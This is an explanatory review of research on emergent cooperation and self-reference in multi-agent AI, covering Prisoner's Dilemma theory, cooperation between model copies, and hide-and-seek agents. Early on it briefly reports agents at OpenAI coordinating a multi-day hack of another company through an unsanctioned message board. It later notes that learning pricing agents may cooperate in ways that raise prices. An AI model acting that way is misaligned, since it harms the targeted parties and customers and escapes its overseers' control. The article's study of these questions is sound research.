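# Evidence for emergent cooperation and self-reference in multi-agent AI experiments

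## What would count as emergence, cooperation or self-reference

In multi-agent AI experiments, researchers put two or more AI systems in a shared setting and record how they affect one another. The setting may be a game with two moves, a simulated town or an online forum with thousands of accounts. Social scientists have run similar simulations for decades, using simple programs in place of people, to study how individual choices produce group patterns such as segregation or cooperation. More recently, researchers have replaced those programs with language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Some of these groups have divided up work, settled on common habits or discussed their own nature without being asked.

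Such behaviour is usually called "emergent", which implies that it arose from the agents' interaction and that nobody built it in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an incident in which agents at OpenAI coordinated a multi-day hack of another AI company through an unsanctioned shared message board. Whether developers should expect more such incidents depends on where the coordination came from.

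### Two kinds of agent

An agent is an AI system that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. One way to make an agent is to train it from scratch by reward. The program starts with arbitrary behaviour, the experimenter's software scores what it does, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring actions more likely. After many rounds the agent has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Its behaviour comes from the reward, the environment and the other agents in the training. The other agents matter because each agent's actions alter the others' rewards while all of them are still learning, as Anagnou and Salge (2026) point out in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. These agents are not trained on text, so if they come to share or to retaliate, they did not pick up the idea from human writing.

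When language models cooperate or refer to themselves, they may be reproducing patterns from their training. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus (pre-training), then adjust it to answer as a helpful assistant (post-training). To turn the model into an agent, they add a scaffold, which is software that supplies memory, tools, a schedule and standing instructions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, explains that predicting how a story continues requires some model of its characters. For example, if Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he wants himself, a model can continue the story well only if it represents the favour, David's temptation and his motive for giving in to it. On this account, post-training then selects and refines one of the many characters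 the model can simulate. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete the account is, but the point about pre-training does not depend on the rest. The corpus contains many descriptions of people who cooperate, betray one another and reflect on who they are, as well as stories in which machines do the same.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, warns of a "thin line between emergence and retrieval". When language-model agents converge on a norm, they may have formed it through their interactions, or each may have retrieved it from what it learned in pre-training.

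### Cooperation and coordination

Cooperation means acting for mutual benefit when one could gain by doing otherwise. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and score as follows, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
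|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. Both players face the same payoffs, so if each follows its own interest, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its move alone. To reason this way, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) notes. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse for the players than steady cooperation, since 5 and 0 average 2.5 a round, less than 3.

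Cooperation in a single round of this game therefore needs an explanation. It is less puzzling in repeated play, because a player can use its next move to reward or punish another player's previous move.

Coordination means fitting actions together, whether or not interests conflict. Drivers who keep to the same side of the road coordinate, but none of them gives anything up. This distinction matters when researchers interpret both failure and success. *Agentic Large Language Models* observes that a language model that fails to cooperate in a mixed-motive game may be bad at coordinating or may have reasoned well about its own gain, whereas in a game that offers no reason to defect, only poor coordination can explain the failure. Similarly, a group that agrees on a shared name for an object has coordinated successfully, but no member has passed up a gain to do it.

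Sanctions can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination problem, a point that Anagnou and Salge take from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. With the payoffs above, if anyone who exploits a cooperator then loses 3 points, exploitation yields 2 points, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Two cooperators therefore have no reason to switch. Two defectors have no reason to switch either, because a player who switched alone would still get 0 instead of 1. Since both outcomes are stable, the players' problem is to coordinate on mutual cooperation, which is better for both.

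### What the agents are able to do

That fine was an addition to the rules, and without it an experimenter could never observe punishment of this kind. An experiment's action space is the set of moves it lets each agent make. Its interaction space is the set of channels and rules through which agents can observe, address and affect one another.

Adding one move to a game can change a player's best choice without making the player any less selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which either player may opt out, which gives both a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If mutual defection gives each player 1 and opting out gives each 2, a player facing a defector does better by opting out than by defecting. Defection therefore no longer dominates, and mutual defection is no longer stable.

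In a two-button game, each agent presses "cooperate" or "defect" and sees what the other pressed. It cannot threaten, apologise, ask a question or bring in a third party, and the experimenter can list every possible course of play in advance. These limits make causes fairly easy to trace but leave almost no room for surprise. An agent with a computer can write files, run programs and perhaps send requests over a network. Nobody has listed everything it can do, and any place where two such agents can both read and write may serve as a channel between them, whatever its designers meant it for. These agents are therefore much more able to surprise the experimenter, but the causes of their behaviour are generally harder to trace.

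A null result can also be misleading if the agents never take the relevant action. To guard against this, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, run their simulated world before testing any hypothesis in it, and check that the relevant actions occur and that the outcome can rise or fall. One of their worlds simulates segregation between neighbourhoods. If no household there ever moved, one group could not leave faster than another, so the absence of flight would not be evidence about the agents' preferences.

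Some experiments that appear to study a group contain only one agent. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of social simulations with language models, describes "pseudo-interaction" designs in which a single model makes a choice after reading that ten others chose option A, although the ten others do not exist. Such a design can measure how much that sentence sways one model, but not how a group behaves.

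### Levels of self-reference

The least demanding form of self-reference is mention, in which an agent uses its own name or writes "I". Language models do this fluently because their training text does, but that fluency doesn't show that what they say about themselves is accurate. Marks and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when a user asked why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, which was running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer.

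Self-recognition is more demanding, because the agent must tell its own output, or a copy of itself, apart from others. An experimenter can test this by mixing samples from several models, but should then check which cue the agent used, since a habit of punctuation might be enough. The next level is self-prediction, in which the agent forecasts its own choice in a situation it has not yet faced. A correct forecast is good evidence of a self-model, an internal representation of one's own behaviour, only if it is better than the guess of an outsider with the same information. At the most demanding level, the agent picks a different move because of what it expects itself, or a copy of itself, to do. What an agent says is poor evidence of this last ability. Anagnou and Salge caution that language-model agents may respond to a sanction with apologies and promises and then carry on as before, so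 they recommend measuring actions.

None of these abilities by itself shows that an agent is conscious. A short conventional program can print its own name, check whether another file matches its own code, run a copy of that code, and choose a move based on the output. Few people would consider that program conscious. Experiments on self-reference can show what an agent represents and uses, which is a separate question from whether it feels anything.

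### Weak emergence

Philosophers use "emergence" for claims of very different strength. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, began with two features that tornadoes, living things and minds seem to share. Each consists of its parts and comes from them, yet appears to behave independently of them. Strong emergence explains this independence by giving the whole a causal power over its parts that does not derive from those parts. Bedau found this "uncomfortably like magic" and of little use to science. In his weaker version, a large-scale state of a system is emergent if one can derive it from the rules governing the system's parts and from outside conditions, but only by simulation, which means working through the rules step by step.

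Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies unless two or three of them are. These rules produce "gliders", five-cell shapes that travel diagonally across the grid, although the rules only determine whether each cell lives or dies. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws off debris and gliders so irregularly that Bedau knew no way to find out whether it would grow for ever except to run it.

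Some philosophers think that weak emergence describes only the limits of what people know. *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, a later defence of the idea, cites Wilson's 2013 objection that a definition based on what one cannot derive concerns knowledge and not the world. Bedau had already tried to answer this kind of objection. He wrote that weak emergence depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, not on whether anyone has found one, and that even an ideal calculator would have to go through the steps. Experimenters can leave the dispute open, because on either view the group's behaviour comes from the parts and their rules.

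Weak emergence is too broad a standard for judging AI experiments. Suppose a researcher tells twenty agents to found a club, and they do. The club's membership and quarrels may well count as weakly emergent, because nobody could have worked them out without running the simulation, but the researcher asked for the club itself. A more useful standard is to call group behaviour emergent only if it arises from interaction, no rule, prompt or reward specifies it, and the agents do not already show it when alone. Requiring interaction excludes cases where agents behave alike without influencing one another. In an example that Anagnou and Salge borrow from research on animal norms, every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source. The landscape explains the pattern, and the animals need not have influenced one another. Similarly, if ten copies of one language model give the same answer,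 the model they share may explain the agreement without any interaction between them.

The opposite of emergent behaviour, in this sense, is designed behaviour, which follows from what an experimenter, trainer or operator put in. Most cases will be mixtures of the two. *Agentic Large Language Models* acknowledges that even open-ended simulations contain design choices that influence the outcome.

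### Rival explanations and how to check them

A researcher has to show that a pattern exists before asking where it came from. Riedl (2025) does this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* with surrogate tests, which compare a measurement on the real data with the same measurement on deliberately shuffled data. One kind of shuffle shifts the agents' records in time, so that each keeps its own rhythm but no longer lines up with the others. If the pattern is just as strong afterwards, it is not evidence that the agents were responding to one another.

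A pattern that passes may still follow from the rules or rewards. If the payoffs make one action best whatever the others do, agents that settle on it have simply solved the game. The rules can also fix the outcome when agents do react to one another. Anagnou and Salge note that high-frequency trading firms react to one another's speed, yet every market with the same continuous design ends up in the same race. Researchers can change the payoffs, remove the agents' ability to reward or punish one another, and repeat the experiment many times from similar starting points. If a pattern persists without rewards and punishments between agents, it does not depend on current ones, though earlier ones may have established it. An outcome that never varies suggests that the structure of the game, or a bias that all the agents share, produced it.

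A prompt may include an instruction to produce the behaviour that the study then reports as a result. *The PIMMUR Principles* criticises a study of fake news in which agents were told to "demonstrate confirmation bias". Such a study measures whether agents follow instructions. The basic check is to run the same model in the same world without the sentence suspected of causing the behaviour. Riedl, for instance, gives a control group only the instructions for a guessing game, while other groups also receive personalities, or personalities plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The wording should also be checked, because a language model may respond differently to two sentences with the same meaning. Liu and colleagues therefore test each behavioural rule in several wordings and on several models.

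A model may recognise a famous experiment from its training data and reproduce the known result (training-data leakage), or it may apply a general human habit learned from that data, such as siding with the majority, in a setting where nothing rewards it. To test for recognition, *The PIMMUR Principles* shows models only a study's instructions and asks them to infer its aim. A correct guess shows that leakage was possible, but not that it caused the behaviour. A stronger test is to disguise the game or change it so that the remembered answer would be wrong. To check for inherited habits, researchers can first test each agent alone. Anagnou and Salge also suggest comparing tasks that state a payoff with tasks that leave the model to decide what matters.

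The effect of later training to collaborate is harder to isolate. Developers reward assistants for responses that people prefer, and they may also train models to delegate and share work. The resulting habits remain in the model's parameters during the experiment, even though the rewards have stopped. Anagnou and Salge propose checking for this by placing the base model (fresh from pre-training) and its fine-tuned version in the same multi-agent setting. If the base model can follow the task, behaviour that only the fine-tuned version shows probably came from fine-tuning. Outside researchers can seldom make this comparison for the leading commercial models, because developers rarely release the base versions.

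On a live platform, a person may have told the agent what to do. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, uses the timing of posts to look for human intervention on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents whose owners can prompt them at any time. The agents' scaffold activates them every few hours, so evenly spaced posts suggest that an agent ran on its schedule, and irregular spacing suggests that a person prompted it. This method detects an owner who intervenes on impulse, but it misses one who puts an order to found a religion in the agent's standing instructions, because the agent still posts on schedule.

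## Theory: why an agent that models itself might cooperate with its copies

An agent that chooses its move based on what it expects a copy of itself to do uses the most demanding form of self-reference described above. Philosophers and game theorists studied this reasoning decades before anyone could test it on a language model. They asked whether a player who cares only about its own score has a reason to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma when the other player thinks exactly as it does.

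### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in a 1983 column for *Scientific American* that rational players should cooperate because they will all make the same choice. In the passage quoted in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017), he treats reasoning as no less objective than arithmetic. If reasoning determines an answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach it independently, so rational players will either all cooperate or all defect. With the payoffs used above, each player is then choosing between 3 points for cooperating and 1 point for defecting.

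Hofstadter called players who reason this way superrational. They take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) mentions a related comparison by Shiffrin and colleagues, in which one person plays both sides of a game under midazolam, a drug that erases the memory of past decisions but leaves reasoning intact. On the second turn, the player cannot remember the first choice but can be fairly sure of having reasoned the same way.

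*Superrational types* (2018) turns the idea into a precise test. It compares only the outcomes in which everybody picks the same action. An action is "superrationally justifiable" if no player would get more from everybody picking a different action. Cooperation passes in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each player gets 3 if everybody cooperates and 1 if everybody defects. The test requires all players to have the same actions available, and it is little help when they need to act differently, such as when two agents must split two jobs between them and do worst if both choose the same one.

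Standard game theory rejects the comparison because it holds the other player's strategy fixed while one player looks for an improvement. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) uses the telepaths of *Star Trek* to illustrate what happens without that assumption. When one telepath changes strategy, the other makes the same change. Superrational players' choices match without telepathy because the players apply the same logic to the same assumptions.

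### The dispute about playing against a twin

Suppose an AI agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself and knows it. Nearly everyone agrees that the two will make the same choice, but people disagree about whether this gives the agent a reason to cooperate.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause. The twin decides separately, and nothing the agent does now can affect its decision. Defection still dominates, so the agent should defect. A causal theorist can admit that two cooperators would do better and still maintain that one agent's defection does not make its twin defect, because the cause is their shared code, which neither can change now.

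*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes evidential decision theory as recommending the action that would be the best news to learn one had performed. An agent that learns it cooperated can infer that its twin did too, for a payoff of 3, compared with 1 if it learns it defected. Cooperation can still be better if the twin doesn't always match the agent's choice. If the twin makes the same choice with probability p and the opposite choice otherwise, cooperating yields 3p on average and defecting yields 5 − 4p, so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

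Critics reply that an action is not always worth taking just because it would be good news. Suppose a gene causes both a fondness for chewing gum and a disease, while the gum itself is harmless. Learning that one chews gum is bad news, but giving it up would not prevent the disease. Causal theorists think cooperating with a twin is a mistake similar to giving up the gum. Evidential theorists can answer that people who already notice their craving learn nothing more about the gene by chewing gum, whereas a player who is still deliberating does not yet know what its twin will conclude. They also argue that causal decision theory can be inconsistent over time. Before the game, a causal reasoner would pay to have both copies reprogrammed to cooperate, because that would cause a better result, but once the game begins, each unmodified copy defects.

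*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points to another position, functional decision theory, which treats the choices of two copies as logically tied, like two calculators working on the same sum. None of these arguments has ended the dispute.

### Cooperation through a similarity signal

One way around the disagreement is to ask what policy a person should give to an agent, instead of what the agent should choose. Earlier researchers studied games in which two people each submit a program that can read the other program's code. If both submit the program "cooperate if the opponent's program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both do well and neither gains by replacing it. However, people can seldom inspect another agent completely, and a neural network would have to take in a network at least as large as itself.

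In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) replaced the code with a single number, a credible measure of how different two policies are. Two people, the principals, each submit a policy, which receives this number and then chooses a move. In the simplest example, each policy is a threshold, and the agent cooperates if the measured difference is no higher than its threshold. The measured difference is the true gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

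If both principals submit a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. If one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, the gap between the thresholds becomes 0.1. That principal's agent then defects whenever the noise is above 0.8, which is 20% of the time, and the principal gains 1 point each time. But the other agent now defects whenever the noise is above 0.9, which is 10% of the time, and the principal who lowered the threshold loses 3 points each time. On average, that principal gains 0.2 points and loses 0.3, so lowering the threshold leaves it worse off.

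A causal decision theorist can accept this calculation, because changing the policy changes the signal, which changes what the other agent does. The reasoning works only if the signal is credible. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an uninformative signal adds no new equilibria. With a suitable signal, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves against a hostile opponent. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theory shows that cooperation is possible but not that agents will find it.

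In the researchers' experiments, agents mostly did not learn to cooperate unaided. The researchers trained pairs of small neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection scored −5. The networks took turns improving their response to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. Of these pairs, 26 settled on partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 runs was about −2.77. The researchers had therefore trained the networks to cooperate with copies by design, and the later training against each other weakened this disposition but did not remove it.

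### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues look for a way for agents to cooperate without any outside signal. A conventional learning agent considers hypotheses about its environment, but not about its own policy, and updates them as it observes the results of its actions. An "embedded" agent considers hypotheses about whole universes, each of which describes the agent's own behaviour as well as everything else. It therefore predicts its own actions along with its observations, and treats both as evidence about which universe it is in.

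Suppose this agent gives some weight to universes in which it and its partner run the same policy. When it considers cooperating, it assigns more probability to universes in which both cooperate, and considering defection likewise makes mutual defection more probable. The two moves are simultaneous, and neither causes the other in any universe the agent considers. They are linked only in the agent's beliefs, because it is unsure what kind of agent it is and its partner may be the same kind.

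Self-prediction is not enough for an agent to cooperate with its copies; the agent must also believe that they are similar to it. Meulemans and colleagues measure how much information an agent's policy carries about its environment, according to the agent's initial beliefs. If it carries none, the optimal embedded agent behaves just like a conventional one. A belief in similarity may well be accurate, since many AI agents run on the same base model and others may have arrived at similar solutions to similar tasks. Language models also resemble embedded agents in one respect, because the same network can predict both its own next words and the reply.

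An agent's belief that it is playing a copy of itself can grow over a repeated game. Suppose two identical agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each of them 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent cares only about the current round. Each starts with a 10% belief that the other is a copy, and otherwise expects a policy drawn at random from a large set. Half of the policies in the set would defect in the first round, a quarter in both of the first two, an eighth in all of the first three and a sixteenth in all of the first four. With these payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile once the belief in a copy passes 50%, so both agents begin by defecting. Every matching defection strengthens the belief, because a copy always makes the same move and a random policy often doesn't. The belief reaches 47% after three rounds and 64% after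 four, and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on.

The result depends heavily on the agents' starting beliefs. If half of the policies in the set would keep defecting forever, matching defections are weaker evidence that the other agent is a copy, and the agents never cooperate unless they initially assign a probability above one third to facing a copy. This matters because a stranger in a Prisoner's Dilemma may well defect too. Meulemans and colleagues use Occam's razor to defend a high initial belief, since describing a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long as describing one with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument concerns the beliefs an ideal reasoner should start with, and a trained model may start with different ones.

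### Embedded equilibrium and Nash equilibrium

The equilibrium described earlier, in which no player can gain by changing its policy alone, is called a Nash equilibrium. An embedded equilibrium also requires each policy to be a best response, but it doesn't assume that the others would stay the same. Each agent's best response is based on the others' true behaviour for actions the agent takes, and on a rule shared by all the agents for actions it never takes. This rule, which Meulemans and colleagues call the dependency distribution, describes how the agents' policies depend on one another.

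If the rule is that twins always make the same choice, a cooperator expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If the rule is instead that the players choose independently, the same cooperator expects 5 points from defecting, and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium under the independent rule, so the new concept does not rule out defection in general.

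An agent that follows a wrong rule may never learn from experience that it is wrong. For example, an agent that always cooperates never finds out what would have happened if it had defected. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents must also learn what their actions are worth, any set of deterministic policies is stable for some set of beliefs that the agents' observations never contradict.

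A later paper, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), proposes embedded equilibrium as a replacement for Nash equilibrium when the players are foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI agents. It reports that such agents settle on stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan ahead, and attributes this to each agent inferring that its partner behaves as it does.

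### Between strangers and copies

Most pairs of AI agents fall somewhere between unrelated and identical. Kundu and colleagues describe such pairs with a similarity value b, the probability that if one player departs from its current strategy, the other departs in the same way instead of carrying on as before. A strategy that everyone uses is a b-similarity equilibrium if no player expects to gain by departing from it, given the chance that the other player will do the same. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b = 0, and when b = 1 it is whichever shared strategy is best for all the players, as superrational players would choose.

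In the game with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, let b be the probability that the other player follows when one player switches. If both players are cooperating, a player who switches to defection gets 1 if the other follows and 5 if not, an average of 5 − 4b, while a player who keeps cooperating gets 3. The player therefore gains nothing on average by switching if b is at least 1/2. If both players are defecting, a player who switches to cooperation gets 3 if the other follows and 0 if not, an average of 3b, while a player who keeps defecting gets 1. Here the player gains nothing on average by switching only if b is at most 1/3.

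When b is between 1/3 and 1/2, neither outcome is stable, so players who could only switch outright would not settle on either. At b = 0.4, for example, a defector gains by cooperating (1.2 instead of 1) and a cooperator gains by defecting (3.4 instead of 3).

The full definition also lets players change how often they cooperate, which makes both mutual cooperation and mutual defection harder to sustain. A cooperator who occasionally defects gains 2 points each time. If the other player copies the habit, it defects b times as often, and the first player loses 3 points each time it does. The two players' rare defections hardly ever coincide, so mutual cooperation is stable only if 3b is at least 2. Similarly, a defector who occasionally cooperates loses 1 point each time, but gains 4 points whenever the other player cooperates, which happens b times as often. Mutual defection is therefore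 stable only if 4b is at most 1. Between these limits, the only equilibrium is for each player to cooperate with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which is about 43% at b = 0.4.

| Similarity b | Stable if players can only switch outright | Stable if they can also change how often they cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Mutual defection | Mutual defection |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | Mutual defection | Cooperating some of the time |
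| 1/3 to 1/2 | Neither pure outcome | Cooperating some of the time |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | Mutual cooperation | Cooperating some of the time |
| Above 2/3 | Mutual cooperation | Mutual cooperation |

The middle range exists because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Kundu and colleagues mainly use payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, where defecting gains 1 point in either case. In that game the range shrinks to a single threshold at b = 1/2. Only defection is stable below the threshold, and only cooperation is stable above it.

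### What an experiment should find

If agents reason this way, they should defect when they learn that their partner is nothing like them, cooperate when it is an exact copy, and switch at some threshold of similarity in between. The threshold should be lower when cooperation is worth more. Kundu and colleagues calculate that it falls from 1/2 to 1/5 if each player gets 3 more points whenever the other cooperates. The threshold should be higher in larger groups. When players pay into a common pot that grows by half before they share it equally, their formula gives a threshold of 1/3 for two players, 1/2 for three and about 0.63 for ten. A similarity score that the agents know to be random noise should have no effect, and an agent that follows causal decision theory should defect at every score.

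The exact threshold is harder to predict because it depends on how an agent expects a non-matching partner to act. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, cooperation becomes worthwhile when the probability of a match exceeds 1/3 if a non-matching partner defects, 1/2 if it cooperates, and 5/7 if it does the opposite of the agent. An agent that starts cooperating at a score of 40% may therefore be reasoning correctly from the first assumption or miscalculating from one of the other two.

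Even if an agent's behavior fit the theory perfectly, that would not show how the agent reasons. Meulemans and colleagues describe a conventional agent that comes to cooperate in much the same way as the embedded agent, but it wrongly believes that its moves cause the other agent to copy them. A language model could also have learned Hofstadter's conclusion from its training text, or could treat any mention of similarity as a cue to cooperate. Tests on language models, which a later section covers, have to separate these possibilities.

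Such results also cannot show that cooperating with a copy is the correct choice. Causal decision theorists have never disputed that twins who cooperate earn more than twins who defect. Kundu and colleagues offer their equilibrium as a description of behaviour and doubt that they can settle whether an ideally rational agent would follow it.

Cooperation between copies in a single round would also not be emergent in the sense used here. The agents do not interact before they choose, so their shared code and what the experimenter tells them are enough to explain why they make the same choice. Repeated play is a better candidate for emergence, because the agents have to discover their similarity from each other's moves. Whether they start to cooperate still depends on the beliefs they bring to the first round, which for a trained model come from its training and its prompt.

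## Agents trained from scratch: strategies nobody programmed

Agents trained from scratch have no human text to imitate, so their behavior has fewer possible explanations. Researchers can test these explanations by changing the rules, the rewards, the learning method or the other agents and then retraining.

### Hide-and-seek

Researchers at OpenAI and Google Brain trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Each game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96 steps, the preparation phase, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, so the hiders had time to run away or rearrange the arena. After that, every hider gained a point when all the hiders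 were out of sight and lost a point when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite scores.

The agents had three kinds of action. They could move by applying a force to themselves, grab the nearest object, and lock an object in place so that only their own team could unlock it. They earned nothing for touching objects. The only other part of the score was a penalty for straying too far outside the play area.

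At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by dragging boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the shelter and jump in. The hiders needed only 10 million more games to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there during the preparation phase. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers started riding on top of boxes, which the researchers called "box surfing". The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts this last change at 458 million games.

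Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve. To test whether this competition mattered, Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely seen before. These agents moved boxes around with no apparent purpose, and moved them less when the researchers used more details of the situation to judge how new it was. Teammates mattered less than opponents, since all six stages also appeared when each team had only one member.

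Larger teams divided the work. Hiders often fetched one box each when building a shelter. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation phase than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. This is coordination rather than cooperation in the sense used here, because all members of a team received the same score and none could gain at a teammate's expense.

### How box surfing works

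Box surfing begins when the hiders are inside their shelter and have locked the ramps far away. The seekers cannot move a locked ramp, but they can still climb it. Boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, so a seeker drags an unlocked box next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box, which attaches the two together, and applies a force to itself. The simulator allows this even when an agent is not touching the ground, so the seeker and the box move together. The seeker rides to the shelter and jumps in.

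Box surfing depended on the designers' decisions to have grabbing attach an agent to an object and to let agents move without standing on the floor. A person standing on a crate could not slide it across a room this way, because they would have nothing outside the crate to push against.

Even so, Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected it, and OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. The designers had written every rule involved but had not worked out what an agent could do by combining them. In a variant of the game, the researchers scattered food around the arena, rewarded the seekers for eating it and the hiders for stopping them, and expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

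Although these strategies were unforeseen, Baker and colleagues describe the game's strategy space as "inherently bounded" and doubt that more training would produce a seventh stage. Agents reached only four stages in an arena without walls, and two when they also had no teammates. Their skills also transferred only weakly to other tasks. The researchers gave them five new tasks in the same simulator and compared them with untrained agents and with agents trained to seek novelty. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three of the tasks, but they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents that had never played hide-and-seek.

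Box surfing still counts as emergent by the standard used here. No rule or reward specified it, and it appeared because the hiders had made the seekers' earlier strategy useless.

### Why independent learners usually defect

Hide-and-seek is not a social dilemma, because teammates' interests coincide and opponents' interests conflict completely. Researchers more often use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether reward-trained agents will give up some of their own reward to cooperate.

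The simplest way to train agents for this game is to let each one adjust its policy to raise its own score, treating the other agent as a fixed part of its surroundings. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of these independent learners, also called naive learners. Each agent remembered only the previous round, so its policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Mutual cooperation scored −1 per round for each agent and mutual defection scored −2. Over 50 training runs the average score was −1.98, so the agents defected almost all the time. If both had played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, each would have scored −1 per round. Both playing tit-for-tat is also an equilibrium of the repeated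 game.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give a simple explanation for why learners miss it. Suppose that a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b, and that the other player's probability of cooperating is higher by r after the first player cooperates than after it defects. Each extra act of cooperation then brings back br on average, so the first player gains more than it loses only if r is greater than c/b. If b is 2 and c is 1, this happens only when the other player's probability of cooperating rises by more than 50 percentage points in response.

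Agents that start with random policies rarely meet this condition. On average, a random policy is no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, so in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, all the agents quickly stopped cooperating with players who had just defected. If they then also stop returning cooperation, no agent has a reason to start cooperating again, because an agent that always defects has an r of 0.

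But agents can also learn to cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that each played all the others. The whole population ended up always defecting when every agent learned at the same speed, but settled on a generous version of tit-for-tat when the agents learned at different speeds. This strategy nearly always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. It emerged because some of the slow learners began with a strong tendency to return cooperation and still had it by the time forgiveness had disappeared, so the others did better by cooperating with them.

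The learning method also affects whether agents cooperate. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied agents that keep a running estimate of what each move is worth after each possible outcome of the last round. The agents usually chose the move with the higher estimate but occasionally picked one at random. Because they never stopped making these random choices, they never settled permanently on one strategy. Depending on the payoffs and settings, they spent most of their time either defecting or playing cooperative strategies such as "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round. Meylahn and Schäfer predicted fairly accurately which would happen by comparing how stable the strategies were. A strategy lasts longer when the estimated values of the two moves are far apart,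 because chance fluctuations are then less likely to reverse their order. The researchers were interested in pricing software, where this kind of cooperation between sellers would raise prices for customers.

An agent's memory also limits which strategies it can find. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a study in which multi-agent training produced a new strategy called "memory-two bilateral reciprocity". This strategy requires remembering two rounds, so the agents in the three studies above, which remember only one, could not have found it.

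### Agents built to influence each other's learning

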